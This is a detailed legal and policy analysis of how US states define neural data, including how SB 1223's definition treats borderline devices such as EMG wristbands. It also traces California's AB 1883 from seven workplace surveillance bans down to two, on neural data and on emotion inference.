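The peripheral nervous system has two parts. Somatic nerves carry commands to the muscles and sensations back from the skin and joints. Autonomic nerves regulate heart rate, digestion and breathing without conscious effort. Together with the brain and spinal cord, these nerves are involved in almost everything a body does, so the words "central or peripheral nervous system" on their own would cover a vast range of data.

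The phrase "not inferred from nonneural information" is meant to narrow that range. Committee staff called it necessary because all human behavior results from nervous system activity, so without it any measurement of a person could qualify. They described nonneural information as the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate.

The statute contains neither the examples nor the word "downstream." A court can consult a committee analysis when a law's text is ambiguous, but it doesn't have to follow one. California's definition therefore depends on a distinction that lawmakers never wrote into it, between effects right next to a neuron and effects further along.

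### Four choices for a drafter

Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, compare California's definition with those of three other states.

| State and law | Nerves covered | What narrows the definition | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1223 | Central and peripheral | Leaves out information inferred from nonneural information | 1 January 2025 |
| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | Central and peripheral | A device must be able to process the data; protected as "biological data", a category limited to data used or meant for identification | 7 August 2024 |
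| Connecticut, SB 1295 | Central only | No stated exclusion | 1 July 2026 |
| Montana, SB 163 | Central and peripheral | Leaves out downstream physical effects, with pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples | 1 October 2025 |

The technology industry wanted California to protect only direct measurements of brain activity. On behalf of a coalition, TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, argued that signals from the peripheral nerves can't reveal anyone's inner thoughts, which the bill set out to protect. It added that every outward action passes through those nerves, so the law could turn the movement of a computer mouse into sensitive data and discourage car makers from monitoring drivers' eyes for fatigue. A few months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration* (2024) had reported that the group was worried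 about devices that track only body movement, such as Fitbits.

TechNet's argument about mouse movements is much weaker against the law that passed. Its letter objected to a definition of "neurotechnology" that was no longer in the bill, and staff explained that the exclusion for nonneural information leaves out mouse movements and eye monitoring. The point about thoughts is mostly right, with some exceptions. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024) cites AlterEgo, a headset that detects silent speech from neuromuscular signals. The headset recognized digits with 92% accuracy, enough to put a password at risk.

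A law limited to the central nervous system, like Connecticut's, would probably not cover such a headset. It still might, because the motor neurons that drive the muscles start in the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system. In *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, Victory (2025) doubts that anyone can truly separate data from the central and peripheral nervous systems because they are so closely linked.

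A legal definition of neural data can cover only raw signals or also what companies infer from them. A rule about raw signals is easy to apply because an engineer can identify the file that holds the voltages, but a company could delete that file and still sell the inference that a user was stressed. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, and Nita Farahany fear that the state laws focus on raw data and miss what companies infer by combining it with other digital records.

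California's text gives some support to a broader reading. It excludes inferences from *nonneural* information, which suggests that it covers inferences from neural information. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) points out that this result would have a practical benefit, because a consumer's right to correct data means more when the mistake is a faulty conclusion than when it is in raw voltage readings.

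Colorado's definition of neural data looks almost as broad as California's, but the state protects neural data as a kind of biological data, a category that covers only data used, or intended to be used, for identification. This limit follows older laws on fingerprints and face scans, which address the risk that a company will recognize or track a person. It also excludes ordinary health gadgets.

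The reanalysis of emotion recordings showed that EEG can identify people, but Colorado's wording covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for that purpose. An employer who hands out headbands usually knows who is wearing them and wants to learn something else. Victory doubts that the wording covers many consumer uses of neural data, if any. Magee and colleagues attribute the limit to lobbying.

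The CCPA's category of biometric information is also limited to identification, so before SB 1223, EEG used to judge someone's mood did not clearly count as sensitive data. SB 1223's 2024 definition of neural data applies however the data is used. However, Spivack and Victory note that the CCPA's extra protections for sensitive data apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a consumer.

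A law can define protected data with a list or a functional test. Illinois's biometric privacy law lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A business can quickly check its product against the list, but lawmakers would have to amend it for each new kind of sensor. Magee and colleagues doubt that it covers EEG, even on a broad reading.

A functional test avoids this problem but can create others. An early draft of SB 1223 defined neural data by whether "neurotechnology" could process it, and neurotechnology by its connection to the nervous system. Committee staff objected that the two definitions were nearly circular and that their scope would shift each year as devices improved. Under a 2026 Illinois bill, HB 5179, a "neural device" must be able to modify the response of the central nervous system, according to the definition reproduced by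 Cooley. A headband that only records might not qualify, even though recording is the main concern in the workplace.

California ended up defining neural data by the information collected, whatever device collects it. The definition will therefore cover any future sensor that measures nerve activity, but someone has to decide for each product whether it does.

A definition can also fail because of where lawmakers put it. Montana added neurotechnology data to a genetic privacy act but kept the act's definition of covered companies, which includes only those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Victory thinks this may have been an accident. As written, the act may not apply to a company that makes brain-sensing headbands but doesn't work with DNA.

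### Borderline devices

EEG earbuds are easy to classify. In February 2026, NextSense launched a pair that plays sounds to guide the sleeping brain into deeper sleep, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). Committee staff named EEG as a neural measurement, so the earbuds' recordings are neural data in California, even with blinks and jaw movements mixed into the signal. If a fatigue detector discarded the brain rhythms and stored only the blinks, that record would be harder to classify, but the device would still have measured the brain first.

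The definition almost certainly excludes pupil tracking, even though autonomic nerves control the pupil and its size can show how hard a person is concentrating. Staff used pupil dilation as an example of nonneural information, and Montana's statute gives the same example.

The definition of neural data also excludes mood estimates from a webcam, since the webcam records only the surface of the face and the mood is inferred from that. This exclusion matters less for employers, because AB 1883 separately bans AI tools that infer emotion from any source.

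It is uncertain whether data from EMG wristbands legally counts as neural data. Meta could argue that the band that controls its glasses measures muscles, not nerves, and that staff listed "motor activity" as nonneural. But Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025) argue in *Mental privacy* that EMG should count as neural data because muscle fibers respond so faithfully to the motor neurons that control them, and they use Meta's band as an example.

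The staff analysis gives some support for counting muscle signals as neural data. If blood flow in the brain is close enough to a neuron to count, the voltage that a motor neuron triggers in the adjacent muscle fiber seems at least as close. "Motor activity" also appears in a list with pupil dilation and breathing rate, so it most naturally means visible movement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Meta's band detects the intention to move before any visible movement, and some users already write WhatsApp messages with it by moving a finger on a surface.

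California law probably treats the data the band collects as neural data. But the law firm still described the status of such devices as unresolved in May 2026, and a company could reasonably argue that the data falls outside the definition. That argument would be stronger in Montana, where the law itself excludes motor activity.

**Heart-rate variability** is probably not neural data. A smartwatch can measure the small differences in time between heartbeats, which may indicate stress. Autonomic nerves help set that timing, so in a literal sense the watch measures the peripheral nervous system. But the same could be said of breathing rate, which staff called nonneural. Some doubt remains because staff didn't mention the heart. A company that advertised its score as a reading of the wearer's "nervous system balance" would also make it slightly easier to argue that the score is neural data.

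A stress score computed from EEG is probably neural data. It comes from measuring brain activity and is not inferred from nonneural information, so on a plain reading it meets both parts of the definition. A business could argue that the score is generated by a model rather than by the measurement itself. It could also argue that the CCPA protects personal information that "reveals" neural data, and that the label "stressed" does not reveal the underlying voltages. Even if the business won, the score would keep some protection, because the CCPA lists inferences used to build a consumer's profile as ordinary personal information.

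Scores that mix neural and nonneural information are even harder to classify. In the construction experiment described earlier, the best model of mental workload combined EEG with pulse and skin sensors. California's definition has no rule for dividing such a score, so its legal status is unsettled. A court would have good reason to treat the whole score as neural data, because a company shouldn't be able to escape the law by adding a pulse sensor to a headband.

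### Whether neural data deserves its own rule

An employer could use a pupil tracker and an EEG headband for the same purpose but face different legal rules for each. Magee, Ienca and Farahany think this is a mistake. Colorado's lawmakers justified their law by saying that neural data can reveal health, mental states and emotions. The three argue that eye movements and heart rate can reveal the same kinds of things, so the same reasoning should protect them. They blame drafters for using a scientific category designed for treating patients and doing precise research in a law meant to protect privacy.

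A proposed wider category, "cognitive biometric data", includes neural data and any other data from biometric systems or body sensors that could "be processed and used to infer mental states", meaning thoughts, feelings and intentions.

Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, reach a similar conclusion on behalf of a World Economic Forum council on neurotechnology. They want laws to protect people against harmful inferences about their minds and health, whatever data the inferences are drawn from, and warn that a rule for neural data alone would leave loopholes and discourage innovation. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he also has a commercial reason to prefer a rule that doesn't single out his industry.

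A definition that covers any data that could reveal a mental state can be criticized as too broad. Magee and colleagues answer that laws on biometric identification have similar ambiguities and that regulators can issue guidelines for doubtful cases. That answer is only partly convincing, because what data could reveal depends on the science of the day, so the category would keep growing as models improved. California's committee staff found the same fault in the early draft of SB 1223. Lawmakers could avoid it by regulating actual attempts to infer a mental state. The law would then cover a webcam program that guesses mood, even if its guesses were inaccurate.

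The Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 1223, wants states to legislate on neural data alone. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) recommends definitions that the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted in June 2025. The delegates also opposed widening the term to data inferred from other body sensors, which they called a distinct category with its own regulatory needs. As further support for a narrow approach, the foundation reports that all four states considered a broader one and rejected it, partly because each additional type of data brings another set of companies into the opposition.

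That advice is useful for getting a bill passed, but it doesn't show that the narrower law is better. The foundation also calls other sensor data much less sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with two findings: Farahany ranks heart rate above neural data, and EEG emotion models perform poorly on new people.

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste offer a more principled defense of a separate rule for neural data. They argue that neural signals include subconscious and involuntary activity, so people can reveal things about themselves that they don't know, and that human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute. Heartbeats are also involuntary, but the case for a separate rule is stronger when it is based on what neural data could reveal in the future. Implants can already decode some imagined speech, and future models could probably learn much more from stored EEG than from a stored pulse record.

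Public opinion does little to support either side. In December 2017, Huang and colleagues surveyed Americans about 33 kinds of personal information, including thoughts, brainwave readouts and real-time drowsiness. The 1,450 people whose answers they analyzed rated some brain data as less sensitive than Social Security numbers but more sensitive than their taste in media, and they didn't rate all mental information alike. The team discarded the answers of another 1,126 people, and probably few respondents had any experience with devices that collect brain data.

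Another worry is that laws specific to the brain draw effort away from general privacy laws. *Brain Data in Context* (2024) argues that stressing what is distinct about brain privacy could weaken the push for stronger privacy law overall. California's record is mixed. The governor vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of all sensitive data, but two years after SB 1223 the state adopted a workplace law that covers more than neural data.

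AB 1883 combines both approaches. It bans collecting neural data, which it defines by source, and inferring emotion from any kind of data. Fatigue and attention are probably not emotions, so a camera that estimates a driver's tiredness from drooping eyelids is likely to fall outside both bans. A headband that estimates the same tiredness from EEG, however, collects neural data.

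## Choosing which workplace uses to forbid

AB 1883 began with seven bans and now has two, on collecting neural data and on inferring emotion. When Isaac Bryan introduced the bill on 12 February 2026, it also restricted facial recognition and gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. It barred tools that gathered information about workers' union activity, inferred traits such as religion or disability, or broke labor or civil rights laws. One set of amendments at the start of July removed those five bans.

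### The bills that failed first

Earlier bills relied heavily on requiring employers to disclose their monitoring. An Assembly labor committee analysis reproduced by CalMatters summarizes several of them. AB 1651, which Assemblymember Ash Kalra introduced in 2022, would have required employers to notify workers before collecting their data, monitoring them electronically or managing them by algorithm. It would also have required employers to show that the technology was job-related and to assess its effects with workers' input. The bill died in the Assembly's privacy committee.

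Bryan's own first attempt was AB 1221, in 2025. It would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool, limited what they could do with worker data, and banned tools with facial, gait or emotion recognition. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file and never released it.

SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill of the same year, reached the governor only after its references to neural data were removed. It covered automated decision systems, software that scores or ranks people or recommends what to do about them. The bill would have required employers to give written notice to every worker such a system would foreseeably affect, banned some uses and limited others. Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools," according to an Assembly Appropriations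 analysis on CalMatters that quotes his veto message. He wrote that the bill should have addressed the specific ways employers misuse the technology.

The veto message can be read as advice to name the specific misuse and ban it. AB 1883 did that from the start, and no version of it required notice. The committee analyses don't say whether Bryan wrote it with the veto in mind. Two other bills that only required disclosure stalled in 2026. AB 1898 would have required employers to give 90 days' written notice before deploying an AI tool, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it. SB 238 would have required employers to report all their surveillance tools to the state every year. It was still in an Assembly committee in July, when its author canceled a hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2025).

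### From seven bans to two

The table shows how AB 1883 changed across its published texts, all of which CalMatters reproduces. The February and March texts agree with each other on every point shown, as do the 21 August text and the enrolled bill, the final version that went to the governor on 10 September. "Protected status" means the traits on which California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids discrimination, such as race, religion, disability and veteran status. "Protected activity" means anything that state or federal law entitles workers to do, such as organizing a union.

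| | 12 February, 12 March | 13 April | 18 May | 2 July | 13 August | 21 August, enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Banned, except to unlock devices or secure areas | Same | Banned only for inferences used to fire, deactivate or discipline | Dropped | – | – |
| Gait | Recognition technology banned | Inferences from gait banned | Same | Dropped | – | – |
| Protected status | Inferring it banned | Same | Same | Dropped | – | – |
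| Protected activity | Identifying, profiling or inferring banned | Only inferring banned | Same | Dropped | – | – |
| Emotion | Tools that include emotion recognition banned | Inferring emotion banned | Same | Tools *capable* of inferring it banned | Same | *Using* a tool to infer it banned |
| Neural data | Tools that include its collection banned | Collecting it banned | Same | Tools *capable* of collecting it banned | Same | *Using* a tool to collect it banned |
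| Must the tool use AI? | For emotion only | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Safety wording | None | Safety uses allowed, unless AI draws listed inferences | Same, but faces off the list | Safety uses allowed, with no such proviso | Same | Same |
| Defense and aircraft exemption | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
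| Workers' right to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The March amendments mainly spelled out which public employers the bill covered. In April, just before the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill, Bryan rewrote most of the bans to cover what an employer does with a tool instead of what the tool contains. The April version was broader than the February original in one respect, because it barred employers from inferring emotion with any surveillance tool, while the original had defined emotion recognition as a use of AI.

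The May changes, which came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, cut back the rule on facial recognition and exempted some aircraft and defense work under federal laws or contracts. Boeing had reported lobbying on AB 1883 between January and March, according to disclosures collected by the California Target Book, a political reference service. The filing doesn't list Boeing's requests, so it is only a hint that the exemption came from the company.

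Bryan agreed to the largest cut at the Senate privacy committee's hearing on 29 June. Staff cited concerns about the bill's breadth and wrote that the amendments would "dramatically narrow the bill." The privacy committee had no time to process them, so the Senate labor committee adopted them on 1 July, and the new text appeared the next day. On 13 August, as the bill left the Senate Appropriations Committee, it lost the workers' right to sue and its coverage of contractors. The last amendments, on 21 August, replaced "workers" with "employees" throughout and changed enforcement by the Labor Commissioner from mandatory to optional.

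Some documents about the bill describe provisions that had already been removed, so anyone citing its history has to check the date of each one. Senate floor analyses from 17 and 24 August still quote Bryan as saying that the bill stops employers from inferring immigration status or the likelihood of unionizing, though those provisions had been removed weeks earlier. In September, *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), from the California Farm Bureau, which opposed the bill, still described a right for employees to sue. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* correctly noted that this right had been removed.

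### What employers objected to, and what they got

By 24 August, nearly 40 organizations supported the bill and more than 50 opposed it. Most of the supporters were unions, including those of nurses, teachers, firefighters and building workers. Privacy groups such as Oakland Privacy and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also supported it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, grocers, hospitals, and associations of cities and counties.

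The most practical complaint was about security cameras. The February text banned any tool that "identifies" workers engaged in protected activity. In letters quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, business groups pointed out that a camera can't turn itself off during a strike. Employees who use company email to discuss organizing also leave those messages on the employer's servers. Cities and counties worried that the ban would cover key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers and workplace chat programs, all of which record where people are or what they are doing.

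Committee staff replied that employers could keep all these tools and would be barred only from using them for some "narrow, overly invasive purposes." The April amendments had already deleted "identifies" and "profiles," leaving a ban on inferring. That largely solved the problem, because filming a picket line doesn't involve inferring who might join a union next month, but the Senate still deleted the provision.

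The objection to the ban on inferring protected status was weaker. Employers said that workers often volunteer their religion, health or veteran status in staff surveys, and that groups such as mentoring programs for neurodivergent employees meet on company software. But an employer doesn't need to infer what a worker has already disclosed. Employers also argued that workers can already bring discrimination claims, but workers can do so only after the employer has acted on the trait, and they may never learn that software guessed it.

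Employers wanted to use facial recognition to count people in an emergency, look for missing persons and catch thieves. The labor federation answered that the technology often fails to recognize people of color, and cited a lawsuit by an Uber Eats driver who lost access to the app after it failed to verify the driver's face. The business coalition had conceded that guardrails might be reasonable when an employer uses a tool to punish someone. The May text came close to that position, banning facial inferences only for firing, deactivation or discipline. The coalition stayed opposed, and about six weeks later the facial recognition rule was gone.

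Employers also asked for exceptions to the emotion ban, for in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving and for software that flags inappropriate behavior toward customers. Lawmakers answered the first request with the safety wording but never granted the second. The safety wording had a long proviso when they added it in April, and they removed the proviso in July, which leaves some doubt about what a safety purpose can excuse. An exception for customer calls would have removed much of the ban's practical value, because it would have covered much of what Verint's software did at MetLife and Humana, Bryan's main example of emotion recognition.

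Opponents also feared lawsuits. The Chamber's coalition warned that "any misstep" in interpreting the bill could expose a business of any size to a suit. Fresno County complained of penalties of $500 "per employee for each violation." Bryan had deleted "per employee" in April, but the Assembly's final analysis in August still included the county's complaint. Removing the right to sue in August fully addressed the coalition's objection but weakened enforcement.

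Employers also got contractors excluded, arguing that a contract already sets the terms of a contractor's job. That argument seems weak here, because a company can require a driver to wear a headband as easily through a contract as through a supervisor, and the recording reveals the same things either way.

Critics of the bill lost on two points. The business coalition wanted a single statewide rule, but the final text still lets cities and counties give employees equal or greater protection. Public employers wanted an exemption, partly because state law already lets their workers bargain collectively and gives most of them due process before dismissal, but the bill still covers them. Oakland Privacy considered their inclusion one of the bill's main merits, since the CCPA doesn't cover government agencies or most small companies.

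### Why neural data survived

In 2025 McNerney had to drop neural data to win votes, yet in 2026 it was one of only two things left in AB 1883. The most likely reason is that nobody defended collecting it at work. In its list of legitimate uses, the business coalition defended facial, gait and emotion recognition one by one, with examples such as studying how employees walk to improve a warehouse's layout. It gave no example of an employer that needed to record brain activity. Emotiv, Wenco and Meta don't appear among the organizations that took a position. Local governments wrote in their letter that some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction," a description that gave little reason to defend them.

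Assembly staff objected to that remark and listed companies that already sell such tools, including the maker of the SmartCap headband. But brain sensors are still rare at work, so a ban on them does not affect most employers today. SB 7 was also a different kind of bill, because its notice requirements would have applied to many businesses. Dropping neural data from it may have been a minor concession in a larger dispute.

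Two bans survived, but the July amendments removed the only provision written for supporters' strongest examples of surveillance against unions, which involved no electrodes. Bryan cited reports that Whole Foods used predictive software to map which stores were most likely to organize, and that Google's system alerted managers to internal meetings with 100 or more people. Nita Farahany thinks keystrokes and social media reveal more than neural data does. If she is right, the loss looks worse, because lawmakers kept the rule on the less revealing source.

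Losing the ban on tools that violate labor or civil rights laws mattered less because the conduct was already illegal. For instance, California forbids quotas that prevent warehouse workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom, whether or not employers use scanners to enforce them.

Supporters made two arguments for the bans that survived. The labor federation stressed that emotion software is unreliable and may be biased. Current research supports the claim that it is unreliable, but this argument gets weaker as the models improve. Oakland Privacy argued that what people think silently and how they feel on a given day are "literally what privacy is made of." Better models make this argument stronger, so it is the more important one for a law meant to last.

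The group answered employers less convincingly, claiming that other methods could do everything the banned tools do "just as effectively." That is plausible for counting people in a fire, which a badge reader could do, but doubtful for detecting fatigue, since the eye-based detector described earlier did no better than EEG on new drivers.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 27 May by 52 votes to 12. According to the California Target Book, one Republican, Laurie Davies, joined 51 Democrats in favor; one Democrat, Anamarie Ávila Farías, joined 11 Republicans against; and eight members of each party didn't vote.

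The official history records the Senate vote on 28 August as 28 to 9. LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026) lists the roll call as 29 to 9 but repeats 28 to 9 in its copy of the history, without explaining the difference. The official figure is safer to cite, but the bill passed on either count because it needed only 21 votes. On 30 August the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 56 to 8.

| Date | Body | For | Against |
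|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Assembly labor committee | 5 | 0 |
| 16 April | Assembly privacy committee | 11 | 2 |
| 14 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10 | 1 |
| 27 May | Assembly | 52 | 12 |
| 29 June | Senate privacy committee | 8 | 1 |
| 1 July | Senate labor committee | 4 | 1 |
| 13 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 |
| 28 August | Senate | 28 | 9 |
| 30 August | Assembly, on the Senate's changes | 56 | 8 |

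The broader May version had already passed the Assembly with 11 votes to spare, so Bryan didn't need to narrow the bill to get it through that house. He may have needed to narrow it to pass the Senate or to avoid another veto. The roll calls don't show which, because the Senate never voted on the broader version.

### Banning a tool, a capability or a use

The amendments tried three ways of writing a ban. For example, a warehouse might install security cameras whose software can estimate people's moods, and the manager might switch that feature off. The February text banned these cameras because they included emotion recognition. The April text allowed them because nobody was inferring anyone's mood. The July text banned them again because they were still capable of it. The wording of 21 August made the ban depend once more on what the employer uses the tool for.

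The July wording could have covered much more than cameras. Many general-purpose AI models can guess from a transcript whether a speaker was annoyed. An employer that used one to summarize staff meetings would arguably have been using a surveillance tool "capable of" recognizing emotion, even if the employer never asked about anyone's mood. The amendments that cut five bans from the bill may therefore have widened one of the remaining two.

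Few people seem to have noticed the correction. The Senate's floor analysis of the 21 August amendments mentions the switch to "employees," some new definitions and "various technical and conforming changes." The Assembly's analysis for the final vote still described the bill as covering tools "capable of" the two banned functions. A lawyer who relied on that analysis would advise clients to remove cameras that the enacted wording probably lets them keep.

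A ban on a tool or a capability is easier to enforce than a ban on a use. An inspector can read the product manual, and the employer can check it before buying. Proving a banned use requires evidence of what the software was set to do and which reports managers saw, and the employer holds that evidence. But a ban on a capability takes away useful devices because of features nobody uses, and it covers more products as ordinary software becomes more capable.

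An EEG headband records brain activity whenever it is on, so a ban on collecting neural data is close to a ban on the headband. That seems right for a sensor with one function. It also addresses Alexander Kies's worry that employers will start by monitoring fatigue and then use the data to manage workers, because an employer that never records the signal has nothing to reuse. A ban on particular uses makes more sense for cameras, which have many legitimate functions, even though it is harder to enforce.

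Research on how workers react to monitoring gives lawmakers some reason to consider how employers use the data. Senate staff quoted a summary of Cornell University studies in which people monitored by AI complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit. These effects were weaker when people believed the technology was meant to help them improve. But an employer can promise help and later use the same data for discipline, so a rule about use has to cover what managers actually do with the data, whatever purpose they first gave.

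### Why notice and consent are weak at work

One advantage of notice over a ban is that it works for tools no legislator has thought of. It also addresses a problem described by Assembly staff, who wrote that many workers know their employer monitors them but don't know how much, or what happens to the information. Oxfam found that Amazon didn't tell its warehouse workers what it used their data for.

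A notice rule, however, doesn't stop an employer from collecting the data. A worker who learns that her headband stores her EEG can only wear it, complain or quit. Notice rules are also hard to pass, as SB 7's failure shows. They apply to every employer that uses an ordinary scheduling program, which gives each one a reason to oppose the bill, while a ban on brain sensors affects very few employers.

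No version of AB 1883 made an exception for employees who consent, although consent would seem to fix the first problem by letting the worker refuse. Assembly staff opened their analysis by saying that people should not have to trade their privacy for a job. They also quoted a 2017 law review article by Ifeoma Ajunwa and colleagues, according to which employers often gather data without workers' "full informed or free consent."

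Consent at work is rarely free, because the person asking controls the worker's pay and shifts. Imagine a trucking company that offers headbands to ten drivers and says wearing one is optional. If nine accept, the tenth reveals something by refusing, perhaps that he sleeps badly or has a medical condition. Even if his manager never threatens him, wondering who will get the next good route can be enough to pressure him. Oakland Privacy told the committee that power between employer and employee differs substantially from power between business and customer. A driver who dislikes his employer's privacy policy for the headband may have to find another job, whereas a customer can buy another brand or none.

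Informed consent is also hard because when a driver agrees to a drowsiness alarm, neither the driver nor the employer knows what future software will be able to find in the stored signal. A driver who withdraws consent for future shifts can't make a manager forget what they have already learned.

A flat ban also applies to workers who may want the device and consent to using it. A driver with a long night route, for example, might reasonably want an alarm that could help prevent a crash. Lawmakers could have allowed voluntary use on strict conditions, such as that only the wearer sees the alert and that the device stores nothing. This would have removed most of the pressure on drivers to accept, because the employer would get no information from those who did.

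Unions can also make consent more meaningful. A union can refuse a headband on behalf of all ten drivers, so no single driver stands out for refusing, and it can pay for expert advice that one driver could not afford. The public employers' point about collective bargaining therefore has some merit, but only for workers who have a union. Bryan's office said that some of the most invasive monitoring falls on low-wage workers in warehouses, groceries, hotels and transportation, and many of them have no union.

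## Deciding whether a device or program breaks the workplace ban

AB 1883 put its definitions in section 1580 of the Labor Code, its two bans and a sentence about safety in section 1581, and an exemption for some federal work in section 1583. To check a particular product, such as a driver's headband or a call center's software, an employer or a judge can turn those sections into six questions:

1. Is the person or organization using the product an employer?
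2. Does it use the product on employees?
3. Is the product a workplace surveillance tool?
4. Does the product use artificial intelligence?
5. Does the employer use it to collect neural data, or to recognize, infer or predict someone's emotional state?
6. Does an exemption apply?

If the answer to any of the first five questions is "no", the ban doesn't apply. Most disputes will be about the last two questions, because the definitions behind the others are broad.

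### Employers and employees

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines an employer as any person or government body that employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else. This covers businesses of any size, as well as the state, its public universities, cities, counties, and school and transit districts. The definition doesn't list federal agencies, which a state generally can't regulate.

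Labor contractors, which supply workers to other businesses, count as employers, and so do the businesses that get workers from them. A warehouse that gives headbands to temporary packers from a staffing agency therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the packers are on the agency's payroll.

To employ someone is to "engage, suffer, or permit to work," a long-standing labor law phrase that covers people a business knowingly lets work without formally hiring them. Legislators removed independent contractors from the bill in August, but a company can't avoid the ban just by calling a driver a contractor. The Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of that kind. A trucking company would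 struggle to prove the second about someone who hauls its freight. Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, lets app companies such as Uber treat their drivers as contractors on certain conditions.

Job applicants are probably outside the ban. Amendments on 21 August removed control over "access to work or job opportunities" from the bill's definition of an employer. The Labor Code usually names applicants when it protects them, as in its section on lie detectors, but AB 1883 doesn't. This matters because employers already use emotion software in hiring. A Senate labor committee staff analysis on CalMatters cited a 2021 University of California, Berkeley study that described HireVue software scoring applicants on their tone of voice and word choice in video interviews. An applicant who works a trial shift is probably an employee for that shift, and a current employee who applies for a promotion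 is certainly still an employee.

The text doesn't address people who work partly outside California, such as long-haul truckers. Their employers will need specific legal advice.

### Surveillance tools and artificial intelligence

A workplace surveillance tool is any "system, application, instrument, or device" that collects data about employees, or helps to collect it, by means other than a person's direct observation. The employer doesn't need to intend to watch anyone, and the definition isn't limited to the workplace or to working hours. Door badges and email servers both qualify. Employers can still use these tools for anything except the two forbidden purposes, so the broad definition restricts them little by itself.

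Artificial intelligence means an "engineered or machine-based system" that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" affecting physical or virtual surroundings. A trained model that turns brain rhythms into a probability of drowsiness clearly fits this definition, but a fixed rule might not. If an engineer programmed a headband to buzz whenever slow rhythms were three times as strong as fast ones, the maker could reasonably argue that the software infers nothing and only follows an instruction. Few commercial products are that simple, though, and a maker that advertises its headband as AI would have trouble making this argument.

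The AI requirement also leaves a more serious gap. An employer could record workers' EEG on a device without AI, then send the files to another company whose AI estimates how well each worker concentrated. The employer could argue that neither product both collects neural data and uses AI. A court could close the gap by treating the two as a single "system," and probably should, because otherwise any employer could avoid the ban by buying the recorder and the AI separately.

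Electrodes collect the neural signal, and AI interprets it afterwards. The ban on collecting neural data would therefore cover almost nothing if it applied only when the AI itself did the collecting, as an employer might argue.

### The two forbidden uses

An EEG recording is neural data, and readings from an EMG wristband probably are too. Pulse readings probably aren't, and images of a face almost certainly aren't. HR Brew mistakenly listed facial expressions and voice characteristics as neural data in its account of the bill, but an employer that uses AI to read emotions from a face or voice breaks the other ban.

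AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state." Bryan's original bill defined emotion recognition as AI that analyzed a worker's "biometric data and physical state," with facial expressions and heart rate among its examples. The April amendments deleted that definition, and the enacted ban applies regardless of what evidence the software uses. Software that reads employees' chat messages and marks some of them "frustrated" therefore makes a forbidden inference.

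Anger and happiness are plainly emotional states. Stress is harder to classify, because people use the word for both a feeling and a bodily condition. Bryan's material for the Assembly lists tools that judge whether a worker is "concentrating, tired, or stressed" as examples of neural technology, not of emotion recognition. That only slightly helps an employer whose smartwatches estimate stress from the pulse, because a court could easily decide that stress is an emotional state. The case for treating tiredness or concentration as an emotion is much weaker.

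Software that reports only what people do or say is outside the emotion ban. HR Dive gives the example of Patty, an AI assistant in Burger King employees' headsets that can identify phrases associated with friendliness. The company told the Associated Press that Patty was meant to coach employees, not track them individually. Counting how often a cashier says "thank you" doesn't involve inferring the cashier's feelings, but scoring how warm the cashier sounds would be much riskier.

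Whether a wellness program breaks the ban depends on whether the *employer* uses the tool on employees, since the text has no exception for those who volunteer. A company that hands out EEG headbands and looks at a stress dashboard clearly does. If a company pays a yearly wellness allowance and an employee spends it on a meditation headband, the company probably isn't using the tool on that employee, as long as it receives no data.

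A company that hires a vendor to collect employees' EEG and report only group averages is a less clear case. The ban probably applies, because the company arranged the collection and nothing in the text limits the ban to employers that see individual results. Before approving a program, a lawyer would want to know who chose the device, who receives the data, and whether employees lose a reward if they don't wear the device.

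### Whether safety excuses a forbidden use

Whether California employers may use fatigue headbands depends on Section 1581(b). It provides that the section "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety," and adds, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications in subdivision (a)." Subdivision (a) contains the two bans.

The condition at the end could apply to the whole sentence or only to the word "otherwise." On the broad reading of the exception, it applies only to "otherwise," so employers can use any tool for safety, even one that collects neural data. On the narrow reading, safety tools must also meet the condition, so they are lawful only if they do neither of the forbidden things.

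Commentators disagreed about how the bill treats safety tools even before Newsom signed it. HR Dive reported that it would permit surveillance tools used to ensure safety, and HR Brew listed safety technology among the exceptions. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm, took a narrower view, writing that safety tools remain lawful if they stay outside "the prohibited specifications." None of them gave reasons, so their accounts suggest that the sentence is unclear but are weaker evidence of what it means.

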